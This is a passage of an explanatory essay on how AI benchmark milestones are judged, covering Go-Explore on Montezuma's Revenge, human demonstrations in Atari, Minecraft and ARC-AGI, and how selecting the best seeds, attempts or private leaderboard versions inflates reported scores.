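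Sticky actions may explain little of that remaining gap. Lehman and colleagues mention that the December figures were higher than those Clune had just presented at a workshop because they had let the training run longer, and that more training would raise them a little further. In the 2019 paper, which tested with both no-ops and sticky actions, the average with hand-coded information was 666,474, well above the original figure (five training runs, 95% confidence interval 461,016 to 915,557). The researchers also had to choose when to stop training, and here that choice affected the scores about as much as the choice of test.

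Before training the networks, Ecoffet and colleagues also removed sequences that exploited a bug in the game, a choice that worked against their own score. The bug, which Go-Explore had discovered, lets the player stay in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Of the 57 exploration runs that finished level 1 without hand-coded information, 51 had exploited it in their highest-scoring sequence. Keeping those sequences would arguably have been within the rules, since the bug is part of the original game.

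### Whether randomness belongs in training

The December results dealt with the objection about no-ops, but Irpan cared much more about how the agent had been trained.

Irpan starts from what a benchmark is for. People want chess, Go and self-driving cars solved by any means, and few would complain if a winning chess program exploited the rules of chess. Toy problems, such as balancing a pendulum, are at the other extreme. An engineer who knows the physics can solve them immediately, so researchers withhold that knowledge to learn which general methods work without it. Irpan places most reinforcement learning benchmarks, including Montezuma's Revenge, nearer the toy end. A method that needs a deterministic game or free resets can't be used in many of the settings the game is supposed to stand in for.

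Solving a deterministic version first may also lead to the wrong solution. Irpan imagines an archer with two targets, a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. Without wind, a perfect archer always aims for the tiny one. Suppose that in gusty wind the archer hits the tiny bullseye one time in ten and the wide one four times in five (invented figures). The tiny target then averages 10 points per arrow and the wide one 40. An agent that explored without wind would record a shot at the tiny target, and no amount of practice in the wind would make that shot reliable.

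Another team had made a similar claim in 2017, announcing a million points on Ms. Pac-Man, where the human high score was 266,330. Its agent saved the moves that completed a level and replayed them whenever that level came up again. According to Irpan, the agent scored about 25,000 without this trick.

Lehman and colleagues replied in the note of 3 December that they had followed what they took to be the standard test and had not known of the shift to sticky actions. On training, they distinguished two kinds of problem. Sometimes an agent has to learn in a world that is random from the start, and then the training should be random too. But engineers usually train robots in simulators, which they can make deterministic and reset at will. If the finished robot reliably finds survivors after a disaster, they argued, it doesn't matter that it first practised without randomness. They proposed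 separate benchmarks for the two kinds of problem, and acknowledged that RND still held the record for the version with randomness in training. The 2019 paper explicitly limits all its claims to the version with randomness only in testing.

This is a good defence of Go-Explore as a method. Resets alone do not make Montezuma's Revenge easy. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that UCT, a powerful planning algorithm, scored 0 on the game even when it could plan inside the emulator. Go-Explore's archive was an advance over UCT.

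It is weaker as a defence of the original headline. Lehman and colleagues say that few people had considered the distinction before, but Machado and colleagues had proposed sticky actions the year before as a standard for both training and evaluation. They had also recommended scoring agents on their performance while they learn, which rules out a separate deterministic phase. However, their main reason for sticky actions was to distinguish agents that memorise from agents that can react, and a test with sticky actions at the end is enough to do that.

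The Go-Explore announcement also claimed the first score above zero on Pitfall, an even harder Atari game, by an algorithm that used no human demonstrations. Readers pointed out two earlier papers with positive scores. Lehman and colleagues kept their claim because, as far as they knew, both papers had tested on a fully deterministic game. Critics wanted to disqualify Go-Explore itself for having no randomness in training, so which algorithm counted as first depended on how much randomness was required.

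### The 2021 results

The team's *Nature* paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), answered most of the technical objections. It tested the final networks with sticky actions and kept the standard time limit. The version without hand-coded information averaged 43,791 points. The version with it averaged 1,731,645, so even the average now exceeded the human world record. With the time limit removed, one agent frequently passed 40 million points, after the equivalent of about 58 hours of play.

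Both versions still explored a deterministic game and reloaded saved states. The paper therefore added a third, policy-based Go-Explore, which must return to a cell by playing. A neural network receives the next cell on the best known route as its goal, earns a reward for reaching it, and then receives the following one. At the end of the route, it explores by making random moves and setting itself new goals. Sticky actions apply throughout training and testing. This version averaged 97,728 points after 12 billion frames of training.

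That is about 6% of what the version with resets scored, so the simulator's privileges made a large difference. It is also more than eight times the best earlier result under sticky actions, the 11,618 points reported in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The comparison is not quite even, because the earlier algorithm trained for 2 billion frames and used the emulator's record of the character's position only for analysis, whereas policy-based Go-Explore had the hand-coded position, room, level and keys.

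Policy-based Go-Explore also used a modified environment. On Montezuma's Revenge, each episode ended when the agent lost its first life, to get around a bug in the Arcade Learning Environment. Machado and colleagues had recommended ending episodes only when the game is over. The change probably lowered the score, if anything, because it gave the agent less time to collect points.

By 2021 the team had also changed its standard for a fair test. Ecoffet and colleagues call no-ops "now deprecated" and leave any work tested only with no-ops out of their list of earlier records. That rule would have excluded the results in Uber's original announcement. The team applies it to Agent57, a rival that had reached human level on all the Atari games at about the same time, and sets its result aside because its test conditions were easier and mostly deterministic.

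### What the later runs could settle

The complaint about no-ops was correct, but two weeks of extra work showed that it did not invalidate the record. The raised time limit did not matter either, since the 2021 average beat the human world record within the standard limit.

The objections to deterministic training and resets took longer to answer. Irpan had written that a solution with sticky actions throughout training and no control over the starting state would be worth paying attention to. Policy-based Go-Explore meets that description, but the team tested it only with the hand-coded information. The versions without that information all relied on resets, so no run in the series shows Go-Explore doing well with neither. Someone who regards both as cheating can accept all the team's published results and still consider the game unsolved.

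Irpan's archery problem is real, and the team conceded it in 2019 with its own example. A robot that explores a version of a busy road where the traffic repeats exactly will find a lucky gap and never learn to use the bridge. In 2021 Ecoffet and colleagues reported that this had not been a major obstacle in their experiments. That is reassuring about Montezuma's Revenge, where a slightly late jump rarely calls for a different route, but it isn't evidence that the problem would be minor for a robot crossing a road.

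Adding randomness to training can reveal large differences between algorithms that otherwise perform equally well. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) compares two methods that reward an agent for curiosity, BYOL-Explore and BYOL-Hindsight. They did equally well on the ordinary, largely deterministic Montezuma's Revenge. When sticky actions added randomness and curiosity was the only reward, BYOL-Explore made no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight explored most of the rooms. Each result rests on only three seeds, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

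More experiments could not have settled what Montezuma's Revenge was supposed to measure. The game Atari sold has no sticky actions, so the deterministic version is, in a literal sense, the original. Researchers added sticky actions because they wanted evidence of an ability to explore and react that would carry over to other problems. Uber's claim was roughly right from the start for anyone who has a simulator and wants a strong player, but the first score relevant to whether an agent can learn in an unpredictable world is the 97,728 from the later paper.

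The threshold for "solved" also changed. In 2018 it meant finishing all three distinct levels. The 2021 paper still uses that meaning in places, but its main claim, that Go-Explore solved every previously unsolved Atari game, uses "solved" to mean surpassing human performance. The paper lists the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge as 4,753. By that definition, RND had already solved the game before Go-Explore.

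## Demonstrations and other human help

Go-Explore's networks learned from recordings that the algorithm itself had generated. A few months earlier, OpenAI had used the same training method with a recording of a person playing. Both projects produced a network that plays Montezuma's Revenge from the start without assistance, but in OpenAI's case a person had already found the way through the game.

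A demonstration is a recording of successful play, or a worked solution, that researchers give a system to learn from or to start from. It is one of several kinds of human help, which differ in how much of the task they remove. From least to most:

| Form of help | What the system still has to do |
|---|---|
| Human data in general training | Find a solution |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Apply the format or method shown to a new question |
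| Training on a benchmark's own public tasks | Solve new tasks of a familiar kind |
| Recorded solutions to the task itself | Learn to reproduce a known solution reliably |
| Starting from states inside a recorded solution | Learn one short stretch at a time |

The order is only rough. General training data that happen to include the test answers leave the system nothing to solve. Some help doesn't fit the scale, such as Go-Explore's hand-written code for reading the screen, which specified what the agent should look at but not what it should do.

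The effect of training on public tasks depends on how closely they resemble the hidden ones. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents improve with experience of business tasks, has five training tasks and five test tasks in each group. Its designers warn that if the training tasks directly show the test procedure, an agent may improve just by reusing a template. They therefore scatter the rules across the training tasks and combine them differently in the test.

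### 74,500 points from one demonstration

In July 2018, OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* announced an agent that had scored 74,500, more than any previously published result. The demonstration it learned from scored 71,500 in about 15 minutes of play. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, explain that they recorded it themselves, as novices, with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. Expert players report high scores more than ten times as large.

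Training used a backward curriculum, starting near the end of the recording. To learn to fetch the first key, for example, the agent started a single jump away from it. Once it could do that, it started halfway up the ladder leading to the key, then before a skull it had to jump over, then on a rope, and finally at the beginning of the game. The starting point moved back whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game.

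This avoids most of the exploration. An agent that moves at random has to get down a ladder, onto a rope, down another ladder, over the skull and up a third ladder before it earns any reward. The probabilities of these stages multiply, so random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

Salimans and Chen illustrate the saving with a toy problem in which an agent walks blindly along a cliff. At each of *N* positions, one of two actions moves it forward and the other makes it fall, and the only reward is at the end. An agent that guesses succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ, so a walk of 20 moves takes about a million attempts on average.

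With a demonstration, the agent can start one move from the end and work backward. If it remembers every move that has led to success, it has only one unfamiliar move to guess at each new starting point. Finding that move takes two attempts on average, so the agent learns the entire walk in about 40 attempts.

OpenAI's post says that the learning time becomes linear in *N*, while the paper says quadratic. The likely explanation is that the post counts attempts and the paper counts moves. A successful attempt that starts *k* moves from the end takes *k* moves, so the successful attempts add up to

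1 + 2 + … + *N* = *N*(*N* + 1)/2,

or 210 moves for the 20-move walk, plus about 20 wrong guesses. Doubling the length of the walk doubles the attempts and roughly quadruples the moves. Without a demonstration, it multiplies the attempts by a million.

In the real game, the agent could rarely reach exactly the same states as the recording, so it had to learn to handle similar ones. Training took about 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors (GPUs).

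### The limits OpenAI reported

Salimans and Chen acknowledge in the post that their method was fragile. It needed careful tuning of the learning rate, the scale of the rewards, and how randomly the agent acted, and some training runs on Montezuma's Revenge still failed. They found no settings that worked for the full curriculum on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. The cost of training also prevented them from measuring how consistent the results were.

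The agent also depended heavily on the game's predictability. With sticky actions, its average score was 10,000, 87% below the headline score. OpenAI notes that sticky actions lower human scores too, though less, and that 10,000 was still better than any earlier published result as far as the team knew. Later that year, Random Network Distillation averaged 11,347 with sticky actions and no demonstration. The comparison somewhat favours Random Network Distillation because it had trained with sticky actions.

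A single ranking of the scores that Salimans and Chen list for rival methods is hard to interpret because the methods had different kinds of help. Two methods without demonstrations had scored 3,706 and 6,600. Three that learned from recordings of human play had scored 4,740, 29,384 and 41,098. Those three needed less control over the game than OpenAI's agent, because they always started from the beginning and didn't need saved states. Part of the improvement from 41,098 to the OpenAI agent's 74,500 may therefore come from a more powerful form of help.

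### Diamonds in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player must first make a series of items from wood, then stone, then iron, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. AI agents from two well-known projects have collected diamonds, but each project removed a different difficulty from the task.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) kept the normal mouse and keyboard controls and used a great deal of human play. Contractors played for 1,962 hours while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. One model learned from these recordings to infer a player's actions from video. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web, which a second model learned to imitate. After further training on videos of the early game and then reinforcement learning,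 the second model collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games, compared with 15% for human players.

Without the human data, reinforcement learning earned almost no reward. Even cutting a log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row with the normal controls. Baker and colleagues put a random agent's chance of this at (½)⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion.

DreamerV3 used no human recordings. It learns a model of how the game responds to its actions and practises inside that model. But in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) followed an earlier project in making blocks break faster, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random has trouble holding a key down long enough to break a block. This change largely removed the obstacle that had made reinforcement learning fail in the VPT experiments.

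| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play used in training | About 70,000 hours of video and 1,962 hours of contractor play | None |
| Breaking blocks | Normal speed | Faster |
| Crafting tools | Dragging items with the mouse | Ready-made crafting commands |
| Rewards for items on the way to a diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Games in which it got a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% |

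The last row does not show which method is better, since the two agents faced different tasks. DreamerV3 also used far less computing power. It trained for nine days on one GPU, while VPT's main imitation model trained for nine days on 720. DreamerV3's easier controls may account for some of that difference.

The 0.4% is the success rate at the end of DreamerV3's training budget. Hafner and colleagues instead emphasise that all ten of their training runs found at least one diamond at some point during training. Three rival algorithms never found any. Faster block breaking therefore doesn't explain DreamerV3's lead over those three, but the paper has no run with normal controls, so it doesn't show whether DreamerV3 would have found diamonds with them.

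Both projects also gave their agents a reward for each new item on the route to a diamond. DreamerV3 got one point for each of 12 items, including a log, a plank, a stick and a crafting table. That list contains human knowledge about how to solve the task, although Hafner and colleagues describe the agent as learning "from scratch". *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a later agent that had similar guidance from a sequence of prompts, which led it through the intermediate tasks towards diamonds.

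### o3 and the public ARC puzzles

For language models, the most disputed case is the benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. These pairs are part of the question, so they do not count as extra help. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the benchmark's designers intended that nobody could prepare for any of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

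In December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 unpublished puzzles. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and the foundation had not tested a version without that training.

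The rules allowed this. Chollet and colleagues write that the public training puzzles are meant to expose test-takers to the basic concepts they need, such as objects and simple arithmetic. But ARC Prize's testing policy aims to ensure that no test-taker, human or AI, benefits from extra information or strategy. Both aims can be met if the public puzzles teach only the format and concepts that a person already knows. If they also teach tricks that are useful mainly on ARC puzzles, a model trained on them has an advantage over a person who has never seen one.

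The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower. ARC Prize reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that it got 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles, which could explain the drop.

But the training data was only one of five differences. The released o3 was also a different model, had less computing power per puzzle, could process images, and had extra training for use in products. To isolate the effect of the public puzzles, someone would have to train the same model with and without them and test both with the same amount of computation. Neither of the foundation's posts reports such a test.

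By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. One of them, GPT-6.2, also scored 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. AI systems can clearly solve these puzzles now, however much the public training set helped o3 in 2024.

Models that have never encountered such puzzles have also become harder to find. The foundation thought that even the released o3 had probably been exposed to them indirectly, because the public puzzles are freely available online.

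### Discovery and competence

People learn from demonstrations too. Nobody disqualifies a chess champion for having studied other people's games, and it would be odd to hold an AI system to a stricter rule. But a system that follows a method it was shown hasn't discovered that method, however well it performs.

Human help invalidates a milestone claim when it supplies what the system is supposed to have discovered. OpenAI states that starting from demonstration states largely bypasses the exploration problem in Montezuma's Revenge, so the score of 74,500 is not evidence that an agent can explore. The claim that DreamerV3 made a discovery is stronger, provided it mentions the faster block breaking and the rewards for intermediate items.

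Help during training is usually acceptable for a claim about final competence, as long as the system takes the test without it. The test also has to make replay useless. VPT passes easily, because each game is set in a new world where recorded keypresses would fail almost at once. OpenAI's Montezuma agent eventually played without the recording, but its 10,000 points with sticky actions are better evidence of competence than its 74,500 without them.

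Help that remains in place during the test should be considered separately. If a prompt contains worked examples, or someone who knows the puzzles wrote the software around the model, the score reflects both the model and that help.

Claims about how well a system learns allow less human help than claims about what it can do. VPT's 70,000 hours of video amount to eight years of continuous viewing, whereas a person might watch a few videos before playing Minecraft. This difference doesn't matter if the claim is that VPT can find diamonds, but it would undermine a claim that VPT learns as efficiently as people do.

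o3 is a harder case because ARC-AGI-1 is supposed to measure adaptation to new problems. The public puzzles did not contain the rules of the hidden ones, so o3 still had to work those out. It is unclear how much the training helped. If it helped only a little, the 2024 score was good evidence of an ability to adapt. If it helped a lot, preparation was possible after all, and the score showed skill at ARC puzzles more than a general ability to deal with novelty.

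An agent that learns from a complete demonstration can still make some discoveries. OpenAI's agent beat its demonstrator by 3,000 points, partly by picking up more diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after a while, a feature of the game that Salimans and Chen had not known about.

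## Choosing among seeds, runs and attempts

Some of OpenAI's training runs on Montezuma's Revenge failed, and the score of 74,500 points came from one that worked. When a method works only some of the time, researchers must choose which runs to report. In selection after the fact, unlike in tuning, they keep the method fixed, make many random draws from it, and report the best. The draws can be training runs with different seeds, repeated attempts at an exam, or near-identical versions of a model.

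### How much luck adds

If one run crosses the threshold with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* runs crosses it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A system with a 20% chance of reaching a milestone in any one run has an 89% chance of reaching it at least once in ten runs. A team that reports only the best of ten runs will therefore probably announce the milestone, even though the system usually misses it.

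Reporting only the best of several runs inflates a model's score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems on an exam. The standard error of a single run's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten runs should score about 64%, even though another run should score about 50%.

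Picking the best run inflates the score most when every problem is a coin flip. If the model always solves ten of the problems, never solves another ten, and has an even chance on the rest, its average is still 50%, but the best of ten runs adds only about 8 points. The gain is also smaller on longer exams, at about 4 points for the best of ten runs on 300 coin-flip problems.

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) point out in *Let's Play Again* that selection also favours erratic systems. Suppose method A averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 2, and method B averages 68 with a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten runs should be about 73 for A and 76 for B, so the worse method wins. Clary and colleagues suggest several corrections, and the simplest is to test the winner again and report the new score. This takes little compute for a trained game-playing agent, which only has to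 play more games.

### Ten identical runs, two different algorithms

Averaging over runs is safer than picking the best, but an average of only a few runs can still mislead. Henderson and colleagues trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on the simulated running task HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a significance test gave a p-value of 0.0016. If someone had presented the groups as an old and a new method, the difference would have looked like a clear improvement.

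That p-value exaggerates how rare such a split is. There are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so a random division produces even the most lopsided split about once in 126 tries. But *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that five runs was the most that any paper in Henderson and colleagues' review had used, including their own.

Some researchers also selected their runs deliberately. Henderson and colleagues cite papers that reported only the top few of several runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions that several well-known code bases had tools for finding the best seed.

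In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how misleading results from a small number of runs can be. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. They repeatedly drew small groups from their 100 runs of each algorithm to see how the results a team reported could vary by chance.

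The usual summary was the median score across games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Many published medians were far too high or too low. The algorithm OTR had a higher published score than DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. A reliable median took 50 to 100 runs, and few teams have the computing power for that many. On the full Atari benchmark, even five runs per game take more than 1,000 days of GPU time.

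Agarwal and colleagues also found selection after the fact in a published comparison of two algorithms, CURL and DER. The published CURL result used a scoring rule based on maximum scores, and CURL appeared to beat DER. When Agarwal's team scored DER by the same rule, it did far better than CURL's published result.

### Intervals and trimmed averages

Since most teams can't run 100 seeds, Agarwal and colleagues recommend that teams show the uncertainty by reporting a range of plausible scores, which they can compute with a bootstrap. A program draws at random from the team's own runs of each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score from the runs it drew. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated scores is the range to report.

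They also propose replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 10, 20, 30, 50, 80, 90 and 1,000, the ordinary mean is 160 and the interquartile mean is 45. The interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median, and one game with an extremely high score can't dominate it. But it is a poor basis for claiming that an agent has mastered every game in a set, because it can leave out the games where the agent fails.

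Some later papers have adopted the intervals. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) calculates its 95% intervals as the mean plus or minus 1.96σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation across *n* runs. This formula gives intervals that are too narrow for very small samples. With five runs, the interval contains the true mean only about 88% of the time, even if the scores are normally distributed.

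The choice of interval is a researcher degree of freedom. In one example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a conservative interval needed as many as 1,000 runs to show a difference between two algorithms, while a bootstrap interval needed only 30.

No interval corrects for runs that the team left out. A team that trains fifty agents and reports the best five will get a narrow interval around an inflated score.

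Rerunning a published seed may reproduce a lucky result exactly without showing how lucky it was. In *GzDRL* (2026), which describes software for training simulated robots, five training runs with the same seed produced learning curves that coincided, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely.

Training language models involves the same problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three training runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tested. Formatting may be part of the cause, since the weakest model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

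### Three scores from the same attempts

Even a finished language model usually gives different answers when asked the same question again. A team that collects several attempts per problem can turn them into a score in at least three ways. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of five problems (an invented example):

| Problem | Correct attempts | Wrong answers | Does the vote pick the right answer? | Solved at least once? |
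|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | None | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3 | Two different ones | Yes | Yes |
| C | 2 | Three different ones | Yes | Yes |
| D | 1 | The same one four times | No | Yes |
| E | 0 | Five different ones | No | No |

Pass@1 is the share of problems solved on a single attempt. The best estimate of it is the average over all attempts, which some papers call avg@5. Here 11 of the 25 attempts are correct, so the estimate is 44%. Majority voting submits the most common answer to each problem and scores 60%. Pass@5 counts a problem as solved if any of the five attempts is correct, and gives 80%.

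Voting needs no answer key, so a user could do it too, with five times the compute. It helps when the wrong answers differ from one another, as on problem C, and hurts when the model keeps making the same mistake, as on problem D. Pass@5 requires the key to identify which attempt was correct.

To estimate pass@*k* from a larger number of attempts *n*, of which *c* were correct, evaluators calculate

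pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

for each problem and average the results. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts are wrong. For problem C, pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%.

The gap between these figures is just as large in practice. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives both for small models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 43.8% over eight attempts, and its pass@8 was 76.7%. The larger OLMo-3-7B-Think averaged 71.7%, so comparing its average with Qwen's pass@8 would make the smaller model look better.

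If Qwen had the same 43.8% chance on every problem, its pass@8 would be about 99%. Its actual pass@8 was lower because it failed seven problems in all eight attempts. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ works for one problem, or for a whole run crossing a threshold, but it overstates pass@*k* when *p* is an average over easy and hard problems.

### Luck on small mathematics exams

A company that runs a model once on the AIME reports one score from a wide range of possible scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each and found that scores on the 2024 exam varied by up to 15 points. They call this a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but independent attempts at 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. The larger figures are more likely to be gaps between the best and worst runs.

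They recommend averaging at least ten runs, which cuts the worst-case standard error from 9.1 points to 2.9. The number of attempts per problem varied widely among the open models they surveyed. DeepSeek used 64 for its published AIME scores, while the teams behind LIMO and Oat-Zero used one.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of one family of training methods, calls a three-point gain on the AIME "usually noise" when it comes from a single attempt at each problem. That is a fair default, because the standard error of the difference between two single runs can reach 13 points, so even a ten-point gain may be noise.

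Averaging five runs doesn't always give a reliable score. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) plots the full spread of each model's scores on the 2025 AIME and warns that two sets of five runs can give very different results. It says small, hard exams are still useful if evaluators repeat them and report the variation.

### A perfect score on MIT coursework

On 15 June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 could get a perfect score on questions from MIT's undergraduate courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They collected 4,550 questions and tested GPT-4 on 288 of them, excluding any that relied on images.

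GPT-4 first answered every question without special help, then graded the answers itself. Questions that scored below 5 out of 5 went to a second round, in which the prompt included similar questions with their solutions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Those that failed again went to a round in which GPT-4 criticised its own answer, and then to one in which the prompts asked it to answer as various experts. The reported score rose from 90% to 93%, 95%, 97% and finally 100%.

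The score could rise but not fall, because rejected answers got another chance and approved answers were never regraded. Exam candidates do not normally learn which of their answers are wrong and then get to replace only those.

Repeated attempts also give a careless grader more chances to approve a wrong answer. Suppose a grader approves 10% of wrong answers (an invented rate). If GPT-4 never answers a question correctly, the chance that the grader approves at least one of its answers is 34% after four tries and 88% after twenty. With enough tries per question, even a model that gets every question wrong is almost guaranteed a perfect score.

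Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, examined the paper the day after it appeared. In *What follows is a critical analysis*, they found that some prompts nearly gave away the answer because the solved examples were so similar to the question. They also reran the first round and, with help from volunteers, regraded 96 answers. About 58% were correct, 32% were wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct.

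Those figures are preliminary, but they suggest that selection caused only part of the error. The paper reported a first-round score of 90%, before any question was retried, so most of the inflation probably came from lenient grading. The later rounds added the last ten points, bringing the score to 100%.

Iddo Drori, one of the 15 co-authors, withdrew the paper on 24 June. The stated reason was a lack of permission to release the data and a model trained on it, not a problem with the method. According to iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* (2023), which summarises a Chronicle of Higher Education report, some co-authors had not expected the paper to go online.

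*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), a later study of a similar question, handled repeated prompting much better. It tested GPT-4 on questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, using eight prompting strategies. GPT-4 answered 65.8% of questions correctly on average, and 85.1% with at least one strategy. The abstract gives both figures. A student who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one should expect the lower score, while one who knows the subject well enough to choose among eight answers could get closer to the higher one.

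### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Companies can also select among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of their models on a leaderboard at once and could publish only the best result. They counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta that were tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competed on the same leaderboard.

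Researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to measure the effect of luck alone. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, so two copies should differ by about 11 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. But the leaderboard still placed four models between them, and a company that submitted both could have kept the higher position.

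The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported two inconsistent gains, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objects that the simulation just draws numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose. In LMArena's own simulation of identical versions, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

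LMArena's figure is plausible if luck is the only source of the gain. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 identical copies should be about 14 points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the versions.

LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that such differences are not a problem because helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. That is reasonable if the company then releases the winning version. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the Arena, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a possible explanation: the Arena had tested a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality",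 which users did not have. More votes on that version would have made its score more precise, but the score still would not have applied to the public version.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. It promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Like retesting the best seed, this should remove most of the luck. It doesn't answer Willison's objection that the discarded scores stay secret.

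Some evidence suggests that heavy reuse of a leaderboard does less damage than one might fear. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, cite a study of Kaggle, the competition site where they work. In that study, rankings on public leaderboards were a good guide to rankings on hidden data, even with thousands of teams competing. However, if every team's score is five points too high, the ranking is still right but a claim to have passed a fixed threshold may be wrong.

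Kaggle's Konwinski Prize avoids the problem by collecting the test questions after the entries are final. Its organisers freeze the submitted models for three months, then score them on software problems that people reported in the meantime, so nobody can choose a version because it happened to score well on those problems.

### When one success is enough

The best of *k* is the right figure when a checker can pick out the correct answer without being told it in advance. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof written by a model, for example. A thousand failed attempts take time and money but do not make the successful proof less correct. Sculley and colleagues note that checking an answer often takes much less work than finding one, as in mathematics and programming. For such tasks, pass@*k* with a working checker describes what a user can get, as long as the report gives *k*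 and the cost.

A fairly reliable checker can still fail badly on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, about 84% of accepted answers are right. On a harder problem, where only one attempt in a thousand is correct, about 9% of accepted answers are right. Software tests are often checkers of this kind, since a program can pass them all and still contain a bug.

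Answers on an exam like the AIME are checked against an official key. Qwen's pass@8 of 76.7% therefore means that at least one of its eight attempts was usually right, but a user without the key would not know which one to choose. Researchers can still use pass@8 to gauge what further training might bring out.

In reinforcement learning, an engineer who needs one good robot controller can train ten and keep the best, and a fresh test of that controller gives an unbiased score. The score does not show that the training method is good, because someone who uses the method once should expect an average run and may get a failed one.

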